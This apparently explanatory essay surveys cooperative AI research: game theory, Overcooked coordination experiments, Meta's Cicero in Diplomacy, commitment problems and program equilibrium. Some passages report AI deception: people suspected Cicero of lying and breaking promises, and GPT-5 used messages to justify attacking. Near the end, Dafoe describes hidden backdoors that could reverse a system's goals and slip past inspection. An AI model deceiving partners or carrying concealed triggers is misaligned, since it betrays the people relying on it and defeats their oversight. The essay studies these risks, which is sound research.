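Both hunting stag is an equilibrium, and so is both hunting hare. If Row thinks that Column will hunt stag with probability $p$, Row expects $p - 1.2(1-p)$ from stag and 0 from hare. Stag is better only if $p$ is above 6/11, or about 0.55. At even odds, Row hunts hare, and so does a Column who reasons the same way. Looking at Column's payoffs doesn't help Row, because Column's best choice depends on what Column expects Row to do.

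Suppose Row speaks first and says "stag". If Column believes it, Column's best response is to hunt stag, which makes stag Row's best choice as well. Dafoe and colleagues call such an announcement self-committing, because a speaker who expects to be believed does best by following through.

The game theorist Robert Aumann objected that announcing "stag" is informative only if a hunter who planned to hunt hare would say something else. In his version of the game, a hare hunter does better when the other player hunts stag, so he would say "stag" too. The listener therefore learns nothing from the announcement.

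With the agenda's payoffs, a hare hunter gets 0 whatever the other player does, and so neither gains nor loses by lying. Aumann's objection therefore only narrowly fails. If a hare hunter got 0.1 when the other player hunted stag, Aumann would be right that hare hunters had a reason to say "stag". If that payoff were −0.1, they would want the other player to hunt hare, and only a sincere stag hunter would say "stag". Even with 0.1, a speaker who expected to be believed would rather hunt stag and get 1, so the objection is strongest when the speaker already doubts they will be believed.

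### Shared words and slow channels

Column also has to know what "stag" means. Common ground is the background knowledge that people presume they share when they communicate, such as a vocabulary or a picture of the physical world. Building it takes effort, but every later message then takes less. Scuba divers use a small set of signs with exact meanings, while American Sign Language takes far longer to learn but is as open-ended as speech.

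Actions can carry meaning too. In Gunboat Diplomacy, a version of Diplomacy in which players cannot talk, they read one another's intentions from their moves. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts how Diplodocus, Meta's program for this version, moved into an Austrian home centre early in one game, which players would often see as an act of war. Diplodocus repeatedly found strong strategies that experienced players avoid, but people may misread an agent that ignores what its moves mean to them.

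Communication channels also have physical limits. Bandwidth is the amount of information a channel can carry in a given time, and latency is the delay before a message arrives. Smoke signals have too little bandwidth for negotiating a complicated contract. A message to Mars takes between 3 and 23 minutes, so NASA's engineers send their rover general guidance and let it steer itself. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, diplomatic messages could take more than 12 hours to process. Such a delay can be disastrous when governments are trying to stop a war, though it hardly matters when firms are drafting a contract. The United States and the Soviet Union later installed a hotline.

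Dafoe and colleagues also treat teaching as communication. A teacher changes its own behaviour so that a student learns more, which requires some grasp of what the student doesn't yet know. Teaching is hard for machines to learn because a teacher can measure its success only after the student has learned, which may be long after the lesson began. The benefits could be large. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, go and shogi, plays better than any person and would be much more useful if people could learn directly from it.

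### Talk between parties who disagree

Economists call a message cheap talk if it costs nothing to send and doesn't bind the sender. Cheap talk generally works better the more closely the parties' interests align. In the agenda's version of Chicken, each driver gets 1 if both swerve and 0 if they crash. If only one swerves, that driver gets 0.5 and the other gets 1.5. Each driver wants the other to swerve, because that raises their own payoff from 0.5 to 1 if they swerve too, and from 0 to 1.5 if they go straight. Both drivers therefore have a reason to say "I'm going straight" whatever they plan to do, so the statement carries no information, and a driver who hears it may pretend not to have heard it.

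Language models respond to cheap talk even where, under this theory, they have little reason to. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) had four small open models play four games for ten rounds each, with or without a one-sentence message before every move. Messages raised the share of rounds in which both players cooperated by 26 to 30 percentage points, depending on the game. The games included the Prisoner's Dilemma and a Stag Hunt to which Aumann's objection applied, because a hare hunter got 3 if the other player hunted stag and 1 otherwise.

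Much of the benefit of messages probably came from making erratic players steadier, and the results don't show that the models learned to trust one another. Messages had a similar effect in a game called Harmony, where cooperating is best whatever the other player does and there is nothing to negotiate. Without messages, two of the four models changed their move from one round to the next more than 90% of the time. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), public messages reduced war between models overall, but GPT-5 sometimes used them to explain why it should attack at once.

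A costly signal is an action that reveals something because it would be too hard to be worth faking. The standard example is a good grade in a hard course. Suppose a job is worth 10 to any student, and earning the grade takes effort equivalent to 6 for a student with the right aptitude and 14 for one without it. If the employer hires only people with the grade, only students with the aptitude will benefit from taking the course, so the employer can rely on the grade. The drawback is that able students must put in that effort to prove something they could simply have told an employer who trusted them enough.

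Parties may also keep quiet because a truthful message would reveal too much. Structured transparency means arranging the flow of information so that others can use it for one narrow purpose while the rest stays private. For instance, medical researchers could learn from many people's health records without reading any of them, and health authorities could trace contacts in a pandemic without tracking everyone's movements. Techniques from cryptography and machine learning make this possible. In secure multi-party computation, several parties calculate a result from their combined data without showing it to one another. In federated learning, a model trains on data that stay with their owners.

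The seller who would accept 80 for a machine and the buyer who would pay 100 could use a secure computation to learn that a deal is possible without revealing either figure. But either could still lie to try to get a better price. If the seller entered 95 and the buyer entered 90, the computation would wrongly show that no deal was possible. Getting true figures requires rules that give both sides a reason to be honest, and Dafoe and colleagues hoped that AI would help design them.

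### Overcooked: partners who aren't copies

The agenda cites an experiment that shows how poorly agents can understand anyone unlike themselves. It used a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a kitchen. The cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, dish it up and deliver it. Both get the same reward for every delivery, so this is a game of pure common interest.

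Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, wanted to test self-play, in which an agent trains with copies of itself. They suspected that its success in zero-sum games would not carry over to cooperative ones. In their zero-sum example, an agent that expects a perfect opponent plans on a reward of 3 and gets 7 when the opponent makes a mistake. In a game with shared rewards, an agent that expects a perfect partner may choose a path expecting a reward of 8 and get 1 when the partner makes a mistake.

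The other concern was that agents might develop private conventions. Carroll and colleagues cite Hanabi-playing agents that used the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that a partner's newest card was safe to play, which no human partner would immediately understand.

The experiment used about 16 recordings of pairs of people cooking together in each of five kitchens to train a simple model to imitate them. One agent learned by cooking with this model. Others learned by self-play or in a population of agents that trained together. Sixty people recruited online then played in all five kitchens, each with one type of agent. The agent trained with the human model did better than both other types in three kitchens and about as well as the better of them in the other two. Overall, its lead over each was statistically significant. In a ring-shaped kitchen, the other agents usually played as if everyone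 would go round in one direction, and kept colliding with people until the people gave way.

The gap was smaller than when the agents played with simulated people, perhaps because real people learned to work around their partners' habits. The imitation model also behaved more randomly than a copy of the agent would have, so it may have helped simply by exposing the agent to more situations, whether or not it resembled a person. Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely, but suggested training one agent by self-play in many different kitchens to help test it.

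Six years later, Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) ran much the same experiment in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*. Their software can generate about $10^{17}$ different kitchens, and their agents practised in these only with copies of themselves. When these agents cooked with people, they scored higher than agents that had trained with many partners in a single kitchen, and people rated them the most cooperative of all the types tested. So self-play was only part of the problem in 2019. Practising in one kitchen probably made it worse, because the agents could keep relying on any private habit that worked there.

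However, training agents in varied kitchens doesn't always stop them from developing habits that new partners can't follow. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested the approach on a foraging task in which two agents must go to the same one of two goals and stay there to earn a reward. Agents trained by self-play with many goal positions coped well with new positions but less well with new partners. When both were new, they scored about half as much as agents that had also trained with a variety of partners. In Overcooked, 73 people played with six types of agent in two kitchens, and the agents trained with both varied partners and varied environments scored highest.

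During training, these agents also had to predict what the game would look like a moment later, which is hard to do without anticipating the partner. They later predicted people's movements better than chance. Zhang and colleagues could also estimate a partner's skill from the agent's internal state, although nobody had trained the agent to judge skill. This is close to the agenda's idea that understanding needn't be explicit. Agents trained without the prediction task did worse with unfamiliar partners.

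*OvercookedV2* (2025) calls the original Overcooked inadequate for comparing methods of coordinating with new partners, and introduces a version in which high scores require more coordination. Coordinating with people is also still harder than coordinating with other agents. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026), which tested 40 people, teams of a person and an AI generally scored lower than teams of two AIs, partly because the participants' experience of the game varied.

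### Cicero: was it the talking?

Diplomacy adds conversation and conflicting interests. Seven players, each in charge of a European power, compete for 34 supply centres on a map. Every turn they negotiate privately in pairs, then all move at once. One player's unit can support another player's, so players spend much of the negotiation asking for support and promising it, though the rules don't bind them to their promises.

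In 2022 Meta built a program called Cicero to play the full game of Diplomacy. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues describe it in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy by combining language models* as a language model joined to a separate planner. They trained the language model on nearly 13 million messages from games between people. The planner uses the board and the conversation so far to predict what each player will do. It then selects a move for Cicero and a move for the player it is messaging, one that would help Cicero and that the other player might plausibly accept. The language model writes a message to fit these two moves. Filters then try to remove messages that are nonsensical, contradict the plan or give too much away.

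To predict player $i$, the planner assumes that the player chooses a policy $\pi_i$ to maximise

$$U_i(\pi_i,\pi_{-i}) = u_i(\pi_i,\pi_{-i}) - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_i \,\|\, \tau_i).$$

Here $u_i$ is how well the player can expect to do, given the other players' policies $\pi_{-i}$. The policy $\tau_i$ imitates what people typically do after such a conversation, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far $\pi_i$ departs from it. When $\lambda$ is large, the planner predicts that people will follow their usual habits, which includes acting on what they have said, and when it is small, the planner predicts that they will do whatever benefits them most. Cicero can therefore give weight to a promise while allowing for the chance that the other player will break it when there is enough to gain.

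The imitation term addressed a problem already seen in Overcooked. An earlier program trained by self-play was superhuman at two-player versions of Diplomacy that allowed no talking, but it did badly in games with several people because it didn't play as potential allies expected.

Cicero played 40 games in an online league against 82 people who didn't know that one of their opponents was a machine. It scored 25.8% on average, while its opponents averaged 12.4%, and it ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, called an agent that could play at this level "a true breakthrough for cooperative AI".

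A player can win at Diplomacy by talking well or by planning well. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) tried to separate the two. They ran 180 games with a copy of Cicero in all seven seats and let three of the copies send messages. Depending on the game, these three could write freely, send only messages about moves, or send random messages from old games. Messages about moves did best, but they added only about 0.2 supply centres compared with random ones (95% interval −0.5 to 0.9). Playing as France, which is easy, instead of Russia added 2.8 supply centres.

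These games provide little evidence about how Cicero deals with people, because copies of Cicero share a planner and may predict one another well without exchanging messages. Wongkamjan and colleagues therefore also ran 24 games in which people took two to four of the seats (69 in total) and copies of Cicero took the rest. The copies won 20 of these games, although they held only about 59% of the seats.

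Cicero was much worse than people at changing other players' minds. The researchers recorded each player's planned moves before the talks began, and counted an attempt at persuasion as successful if the player then made a suggested move that hadn't been in the plan. People succeeded in 21.1% of their attempts to persuade other people, while Cicero succeeded in 10.9%. People also suspected 14.4% of Cicero's messages of being lies, twice the rate for messages from other people. An automatic check suggested that Cicero broke its promises less often than people did, but the check was right only about half the time when it flagged a broken promise.

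Unlike the opponents in 2022, these players knew they were facing machines, and by the end of a game they could usually tell which players were machines. Some of Cicero's trouble with persuasion may therefore have come from distrust of machines. Even so, Cicero's wins seem to have come mostly from planning, so its record is weaker evidence of cooperative skill than LeCun's remark suggests.

Communication is correlated with success when people play Diplomacy against one another. Li, Ng and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, used a language model to label messages for eight tactics, such as discussing moves, building rapport and apologising. Players who used each tactic tended to gain more supply centres that game year, with correlations between 0.13 and 0.24. These correlations are modest, and success may lead to communication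 instead, since a player with good prospects has more to discuss and more people to discuss it with.

By 2025 ordinary language models could also play the full game of Diplomacy. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) found that models with 24 billion parameters, small for the time, could finish and win a game for about a dollar. But Diplomacy depends so much on planning that it is a poor test of how much communication helps.

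*Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler game of conquest, designed to reduce the advantage of good planning. Four players each have a secret goal of capturing two regions, see only the territory they hold or border, and can make private, non-binding deals. People won 41.5% of the games they played against three AI opponents. Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the best models tested, won 44.6% from the same starting positions, but the difference is not statistically significant.

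Across a larger set of games, agents drawn from six models won 22.2% of the time. When O'Neill and colleagues barred an agent from negotiating, its win rate fell to 12.3%, and when they told it to deal with only one partner, it fell to 16.7%. Negotiating clearly helped the agent, at least in this game. But the barred agent's three rivals could still make deals with one another, so the drop shows how much an agent loses when it alone is left out of the talks. It doesn't show how the group would fare if nobody could talk.

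## Commitment

Two players in the Prisoner's Dilemma can fail to cooperate even if they understand the game fully and can talk for as long as they like. Each gains by defecting whatever the other does, so neither has reason to believe the other's promise to cooperate. Dafoe and colleagues call this inability to make credible threats or promises a commitment problem.

Societies have solved many commitment problems so well that people hardly notice them. A buyer who pays first may get faulty goods or nothing, and a seller who ships first may never be paid. Credit cards and consumer protection laws let them trade anyway. Constitutions similarly help rulers make believable promises. Rulers who can't make such promises, or can't trust those of their challengers, may have no options left but repression or civil war.

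### Why rational states fight

Much of the theory comes from the study of war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asks why states fight when war is costly and both sides would be better off agreeing in advance to whatever the war would have decided. Suppose two states are dividing $100. Either can start a war, which costs each state $20 and gives each a 50% chance of winning the full $100. War is then worth 0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30 to each, so both would prefer any split that gives each more than $30.

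In general, let $p$ be state A's chance of winning, and let $c_A$ and $c_B$ be the two states' costs of war as fractions of the prize. If the states care only about their average gain, both prefer peace whenever A's share $x$ satisfies

$$p - c_A < x < p + c_B.$$

This range always exists if war causes any losses and the prize can be divided freely. An explanation of war therefore has to show why the two sides couldn't find a deal in this range, or couldn't keep to one, and not just that war looked worthwhile to both.

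Fearon gives three possible explanations. One is that states have private information and reason to misrepresent it. If both states feel sure of victory, each expects war to be worth $80, and no split of $100 satisfies them both. Talking may not help. Before their 1904 war, Japan knew the quality of its army much better than Russia did. But the Russians had no reason to believe a Japanese boast, and if Japan had explained how it planned to win, the plan would have been less likely to work.

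Another cause of failed cooperation is the inability to commit. Fearon describes two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than have a gunfight, although each would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other to keep the peace. Meeting repeatedly doesn't help, because the one who is killed can't retaliate.

States are in the same position if attacking first brings a large enough advantage. In the $100 example, suppose whoever attacks first wins 75% of the time. A surprise attack is then worth $55, and no split of $100 gives both states that much. Both would still prefer $50 each to a war they start at the same moment, which is worth $30 to each. Fearon doubted that this had caused wars by itself, since even in July 1914 Europe's leaders didn't reason this way. He thought it more likely that first-strike advantages narrow the range of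 possible deals and so make the other problems harder to solve.

A shift in power can have the same effect. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives a condition for when this happens. Suppose war would destroy a fifth of a territory's value, and the rising state's chance of winning is about to go from 40% to 70%. If the declining state fights now, it can expect 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 of the territory's value. If it waits, the rising state will be able to demand 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, which leaves 0.44. A patient declining state therefore attacks, although a permanent even split would be better for both. The rising state would willingly promise such a split now, but it would have reason to break the promise once it became stronger. If its chance of winning were to rise only to 60%, waiting would leave the declining state 0.52, and it would have no reason to attack.

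Fearon's remaining explanation is that the stakes can't be divided, as when two princes claim one throne. He found this less convincing, because states can pay each other, link one dispute to another or draw lots, as Mafia families apparently did over construction contracts.

Powell argued that indivisible stakes are really a commitment problem. If one side would win a war for the throne 60% of the time, and the war would destroy a fifth of the throne's value, fighting is worth 0.48 to that side and 0.32 to the other. A lottery with the same odds is worth 0.6 and 0.4. Both should prefer the lottery, but whoever loses it gets nothing and would do better to fight, and the two sides have no way to bind the loser to the result. Powell concluded that war between rational states has two explanations, information and commitment.

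In his 80,000 Hours interview, Dafoe attributed a broader claim to Powell, that "basically everything is a commitment problem", because any two parties who could commit to obeying a judge could avoid the conflict. Powell's article keeps informational problems separate, with good reason. The two states that each feel sure of victory would both welcome a judge who could work out which of them would win and award it the whole $100, since each expects $100 from the judge and only $80 from war. But committing to a judge would solve their problem only if the judge could learn military secrets that both states have reason to hide or exaggerate.

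### One promise that fails and one that works

These are the payoffs that Dafoe and colleagues use for the Prisoner's Dilemma.

| | Column: C | Column: D |
|---|---|---|
| **Row: C** | 1, 1 | −0.5, 1.5 |
| **Row: D** | 1.5, −0.5 | 0, 0 |

Suppose Row can make a binding promise that Column sees before choosing. If Row promises to cooperate whatever Column does, Column gets 1 by cooperating and 1.5 by defecting, so Column defects. Row then gets −0.5, which is worse than the 0 both would have got without the promise, so a sensible Row would never make it.

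Now suppose Row commits to cooperating if and only if Column does. Column gets 1 by cooperating, because Row will cooperate too, and 0 by defecting, because Row will defect. Column's best reply is to cooperate, so Row gets 1 instead of 0, and only Row had to commit.

Row needs a binding device for only half of the promise. If Column defects, Row already prefers to defect, since 0 is better than −0.5. If Column cooperates, Row would get 1.5 by defecting and only 1 by cooperating, so something has to prevent Row from defecting. Row's choice must also depend on Column's actual move, so either Row moves second or some mechanism carries out the promise once Column's move is known. An ordinary one-shot game, in which both players choose at the same time, has no such mechanism.

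### Chicken, where one visible commitment is enough

The agenda's payoffs for Chicken were 1 each if both drivers swerve, 0 each if they crash, and 0.5 for a lone swerver against 1.5 for the other driver. Without a convention or a signal to tell them apart, the drivers may end up in the equilibrium in which both choose at random. Let $q$ be the chance that the other driver swerves. Swerving then yields $q + 0.5(1-q)$ on average and going straight yields $1.5q$. A driver is willing to randomise only if the two are equal:

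$$0.5 + 0.5q = 1.5q, \quad\text{so}\quad q = 0.5.$$

Each driver swerves half the time, they crash a quarter of the time, and each gets 0.75 on average.

If one driver visibly commits to going straight, for example by throwing the steering wheel out of the window, the other gets 0.5 by swerving or 0 by going straight, and so swerves. The committed driver gets 1.5 and nobody crashes. An unconditional commitment is enough here, unlike in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

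One-sided commitment raises the drivers' total payoff from 1.5 to 2, but the driver who swerves gets 0.5, less than the 0.75 each driver averages under random play. It is therefore not a Pareto improvement over what the drivers could expect beforehand. It would be if they tossed a coin to decide who commits, because each could then expect 1. Commitment can also be used as a threat, and if both drivers throw out their steering wheels at once, they crash.

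### Kinds of commitment

Dafoe and colleagues classify commitments in two ways. A commitment is unilateral if one agent can make it alone and multilateral if several have to consent. It is conditional if it depends on what others do or on some event, and unconditional otherwise.

| | Unconditional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| **Unilateral** | A large firm adopts a technical standard for good | A shop promises to match any competitor's price |
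| **Multilateral** | Several states bind themselves to one way of choosing a president | Two firms sign a contract under which each performs if the other does |

Unilateral unconditional commitments are the easiest to make, because an agent often only has to do something hard to undo. They work best for an agent large enough to change what others expect, such as the "anchor tenant" whose early lease persuades smaller shops to move into a new development.

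Unilateral conditional commitments are more powerful but harder to construct, because they bind the agent to more complicated behaviour. Solving a commitment problem this way also isn't always good for outsiders. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* notes that when sellers promise to match competitors' prices, charging the monopoly price can become the best choice for all of them. A seller who undercuts the others wins no customers, because the others automatically match the lower price.

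Dafoe and colleagues think that most conditional commitments in society may be multilateral, as contracts are. But several unilateral conditional promises can add up to a joint commitment. Their example is the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact. Americans elect their president through electors, and nearly every state awards all of its electors to the candidate who wins that state. A state that joins the compact promises to award its electors to the winner of the national vote instead, but only once enough other states have made the same promise. Each state can therefore join on its own without the risk of going first. Once enough have joined, the result is the same as if they had all signed a single unconditional agreement. The compact requires no change to the Constitution.

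### What can bind an agent

A commitment device can work by changing an agent's incentives or by removing its options. An invading general who burns his boats removes the option of retreat. A deposit changes incentives. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, Row could give a third party a deposit worth 0.6, which Row would forfeit if it defected while Column cooperated. Defecting would then bring Row 0.9, less than the 1 from keeping the promise.

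Dafoe and colleagues discuss four kinds of commitment device that depend on some social infrastructure. Reputation works like a deposit, because an agent that breaks its word loses something valuable in later dealings. In delegation, the parties hand the decision to a mediator or authority they all trust. Contracts usually need a legal system to enforce them. Hardware and cryptography may reduce that need. For example, "smart contracts" are programs that carry out an agreement automatically when its conditions are met. Tamper-proof recordings from a self-driving car's sensors could also settle who caused an accident.

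Agents may also be able to commit in small steps, so that neither has to trust the other much. In *AI Agents May Cooperate Better If They Don’t Resemble Us*, Conitzer shows how two programs could do this in a Prisoner's Dilemma with the same payoffs as the exchange of caps. Both get 2 if both give and 1 if both keep, and a lone keeper gets 3. Rose's program starts with a line that makes it give with probability 40%. Bill must then add such a line to his own program. If he refuses, he can expect at most 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.8, which is less than the 2 he would get from full cooperation. Rose then adds another line, which applies if her first one didn't make her give, and it is Bill's turn again.

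The same calculation works at every later step. Whoever stops adding lines can expect less than 2, though the loss from stopping shrinks as the programs grow. By continuing, the two sides can bring the chance that both give as close to certainty as they like. The method works only if each side can check that the other has added its line and can't delete it. Software is easier to check than a person's intentions, which is one reason some researchers expect machines to make commitments that people can't.

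### Programs that read each other

In *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023) argue that game theory needs new foundations for advanced AI because designers can copy a machine and show its code to others, which they can't do with a person. They also argue that aligning each machine with human aims won't be enough, and give an example in which two agents each provide part of a service.

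Two agents each provide one part of a service and choose its quality, from 0 to 7. The overall quality is the lower of the two, and people care only about that. Each agent's payoff is the overall quality plus a bonus of 4 for whichever agent chose the lower quality, split equally if they tie. If both choose 7, each gets 7 + 2 = 9. An agent that drops to 6 gets 6 + 4 = 10, so the other has reason to drop to 5, and so on. The only equilibrium is for both to choose 0, where each gets 2.

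A bonus of 4 on a scale of 7 is a large misalignment, but Conitzer and Oesterheld point out that the agents can be arbitrarily close to perfectly aligned if the scale has enough levels. The failure depends on the size of the bonus relative to one step in quality. An agent that undercuts an equal partner loses one step and gains half the bonus, so undercutting benefits it only if the bonus is worth more than two steps. With a bonus of 1, both agents could safely stay at 7. The example shows that nearly aligned agents can fail badly together, but not how often they would.

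If an agent plays the Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy of itself, the copy will probably make the same choice. Evidential decision theory judges an action by the outcome the agent would expect if it learned it had taken that action, so it recommends cooperating. Causal decision theory counts only the action's effects, and it recommends defecting because one agent's choice doesn't cause the other's. Philosophers have argued about such cases since 1969. Conitzer and Oesterheld want to know how to build learning agents that cooperate in them, a question the philosophical debate does little to answer.

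"Open Problems in Cooperative AI" gives an example of agents that can read each other's code. Two charitable funds each have their last $10,000 to spend. Both value a dollar spent against global warming at 2. Each values a dollar spent cleaning its own town's streets at 3, and a dollar spent cleaning the other town's at 0. If both spend on their own towns, each gets a value of 30,000. If both spend on global warming, each gets 40,000, because it also values the other's spending. But a fund that cleans its streets while the other fights global warming gets 50,000, so the funds face a Prisoner's Dilemma. If both use open-source AI systems to decide, perhaps because their donors demand transparency, each system could make its donation depend on how the other works.

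*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) gives a simple version of this idea. Each player submits a program that chooses a move for them, and each program can read the other's text. Suppose both players submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. The texts match, so both programs cooperate. If one player submits anything else, the other player's program defects, so in the agenda's Prisoner's Dilemma the player who switched gets at most 0 instead of 1. Neither player can gain by changing programs alone, which makes the pair a program equilibrium. The players can therefore cooperate in a game played only once, without a court to enforce an agreement.

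Tennenholtz then proved a more general result. Each player has a security level, the lowest payoff the others can force on a player who responds as well as possible. Any combination of strategies that gives every player at least their security level can arise in a program equilibrium. Each program contains the agreed strategies and a punishment for each player, which it carries out if that player's program has a different text.

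The theorem allows many bad bargains as well as good ones. In the agenda's Prisoner's Dilemma, the security level is 0. Two identical programs could have Row always cooperate while Column cooperates only half the time, for average payoffs of 0.25 and 1.25. Row would still rather submit this program than be punished and get at most 0. Commitment lets the players reach an agreement, but they still have to decide which one, as in the concert game.

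The equilibrium is also fragile. Two programs that behave identically will defect against each other if one contains an extra comment. The two funds' systems would almost certainly differ, if only because each has code for its own town.

In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2018) proposed a program that responds to the other program's behaviour instead. With a small probability, say 1%, it cooperates without running a simulation. Otherwise it simulates what the other program would do against it, and does the same. When two such programs meet, each simulates the other simulating it, but each level of simulation has a 1% chance of being the last. The simulations therefore end, after about a hundred levels on average, with a program that cooperates. Since every level copies the one below, both programs cooperate. Against a program that always defects, Oesterheld's program cooperates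 only 1% of the time, so the defector averages 0.015 in the agenda's game instead of the 1 it would get from mutual cooperation.

Oesterheld compares the program to tit-for-tat, except that it responds to a simulation of its opponent instead of the previous round. Other researchers have designed programs that cooperate if they can prove that their opponent will. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer study the wider family of programs that simulate their opponents. They note that these programs respond the same way to any two opponents that behave alike.

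All this theory is written from the point of view of whoever submits the program. It doesn't explain how an AI system in such a game should reason, or how the system could learn to use a program like Oesterheld's. Conitzer and Oesterheld list both as open problems. The theory also assumes that the code a player shows is the code that will run.

### Sealed bargaining and a jointly built AI

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Dafoe described two ways in which AI might help people make agreements they can't make now. One is to put two parties' AI delegates in a sealed box to bargain. Only a proposed deal, or a message that there is none, can come out. People often bargain slowly and hide what they know because the other side could use it against them later. If nothing else leaves the box, the delegates could speak more freely.

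In the box, a seller's delegate could disclose the lowest price the seller would accept without risking a leak. But, as with secure computation, it could still get a better price by overstating that limit. To prevent this, either the delegate would have to prove the limit or the box would need rules that reward honesty. The box also depends on a commitment, because both parties would have to trust that it will erase the delegates' memories.

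Dafoe credited the other idea to the researcher Carl Shulman. Two AI systems that don't trust each other could build a third AI together from scratch. After each had checked that the new system had no secret bias towards the other side, they would give it the power to decide for both, so they would have the judge that rival states lack.

Wiblin, the host, objected that relying on a solution to the commitment problem is hardly a strategy, since people have failed to solve it throughout history. Dafoe agreed that nobody should count on a solution, but thought AI might help people get much further with the problem than they expect.

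Dafoe's worry about inspection explains why the third AI has to be new. If two existing systems examined each other's neural networks, they could still miss a backdoor, a small change hidden by a developer that makes a system behave differently when it meets a particular trigger. Dafoe said that this could be as subtle as a single neuron that reverses the system's goals, and the other side might read every neuron without noticing it. A backdoor would also undermine Wiblin's suggestion that a developer could prove a system trustworthy by letting others test copies of it, because the copies would behave well until someone used the trigger.

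Building a system together lets both sides watch every step, which should make a backdoor harder to insert than if one side built it alone. They would still have to check the training data, the software and the chips, any of which might conceal a backdoor. Once the third AI was ready, each side would also have to give up its power in a way it couldn't reverse after an unwelcome decision.

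## Institutions

"Open Problems in Cooperative AI" defines an institution as any system of beliefs, norms or rules that shapes how the members of a group behave. The simplest kind is a convention, a habit that lasts because everyone expects everyone else to follow it. For example, drivers can settle on one side of the road before any law requires it. A norm adds informal rewards and punishments, such as complaints when someone jumps a queue. Formal rules, such as those in a constitution, also assign roles, powers and penalties.

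If "institution" is defined this broadly, the claim that cooperation may be impossible without institutions is nearly true by definition. Two stag hunters who each expect the other to hunt stag already have a convention, so saying they need an institution adds little to saying they need matching expectations. The claim has more content when an institution changes the game itself, by altering the payoffs or linking one game to another.

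"Open Problems in Cooperative AI" cites Fearon's conjecture that designing institutions, or "changing the game", is the harder and more important kind of cooperation problem. In the abstract of his talk at the 2020 workshop, *Two Kinds of Cooperative AI Challenges*, Fearon writes that it is fairly clear how AI could help people reach a good outcome under existing rules. He finds it less clear how AI could help write the rules, and asks whether there could be "an AI of constitutional design".

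One reason to believe the conjecture is that a good rule improves every later interaction it covers. Another is that the parties may want different rules, so writing the rules is itself a cooperation problem. The principals who had to decide how flexible to make their delegates faced this problem.

### Repeating the Prisoner's Dilemma

In the agenda's Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 1.5 and the other player gets −0.5. A large enough legal fine for defecting would work like the deposit in the earlier example. Repeating the game can sustain cooperation without a fine or a deposit.

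Let $\delta$ be how much the next round counts compared with the present one. It is below 1 if the players are impatient or if the game might end. Suppose both players cooperate until someone defects, and then defect forever. A player who keeps cooperating gets 1 in every round, and one who defects gets 1.5 now and nothing afterwards. Cooperation therefore holds when

$$1 + \delta + \delta^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-\delta} \ge 1.5, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad \delta \ge \tfrac{1}{3}.$$

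If each round counts half as much as the one before, cooperating is worth 2 and defecting 1.5. If each round counts only a fifth as much, cooperating is worth 1.25, which is less than defecting, so cooperation breaks down.

The threat is believable, because once both players are defecting, neither gains by going back to cooperation alone. Game theorists call such a pair of strategies a subgame-perfect equilibrium, meaning that it is stable after every possible history of play. But permanent retaliation is harsh, because a single accidental defection ends cooperation for good. If each player defects by accident in one round out of a hundred, this will happen after about 50 rounds on average.

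Dafoe and colleagues give the more forgiving tit-for-tat as their example of a subgame-perfect equilibrium. With their payoffs, this is correct only if $\delta$ is exactly one third. Suppose both players use tit-for-tat and Row defects once. Column should now defect while Row cooperates, then Row should defect while Column cooperates, and so on forever. But Column could forgive Row instead and get 1 in every round. Column prefers to punish only if

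$$\frac{1.5 - 0.5\delta}{1-\delta^2} \ge \frac{1}{1-\delta}, \quad\text{that is, only if}\quad \delta \le \tfrac{1}{3}.$$

Row's original defection gave Row the same alternating sequence of payoffs, beginning with 1.5. Row is deterred from defecting only if that sequence is worth no more than steady cooperation, which requires $\delta \ge 1/3$. Every other history leads to one of these two conditions.

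When $\delta$ is above one third, tit-for-tat is still an equilibrium from the first round, but it relies on a punishment that the punisher would rather skip. The error doesn't affect the wider point, since permanent retaliation works for any $\delta$ of at least one third.

Repeating a game makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. Two players who always defect are also in equilibrium, however much they care about the future, so they still need a norm that leads them to expect cooperation from each other. Linking different games can also make cooperation possible. Dafoe and colleagues give the example of trade negotiations in the World Trade Organization, where a government that breaks one promise may lose more in its other dealings than it gained by breaking it.

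### Norms, protocols and reputations

Decentralised institutions have no trusted authority to make and enforce decisions. They often begin by trial and error and become formal later. Users of a file-sharing network, for example, may start refusing to share with anyone who doesn't share back. The network's programmers can then write this norm into the software by slowing the service for users who contribute nothing.

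Researchers had already built agents that follow norms chosen in advance, which reduces the need to negotiate, and had studied how norms emerge in simulated groups. Dafoe and colleagues wanted algorithms that could predict which norms would work best, and agents that could apply a familiar norm in new circumstances and with new partners. They also wanted to know how mixed groups of people and machines would create and enforce norms.

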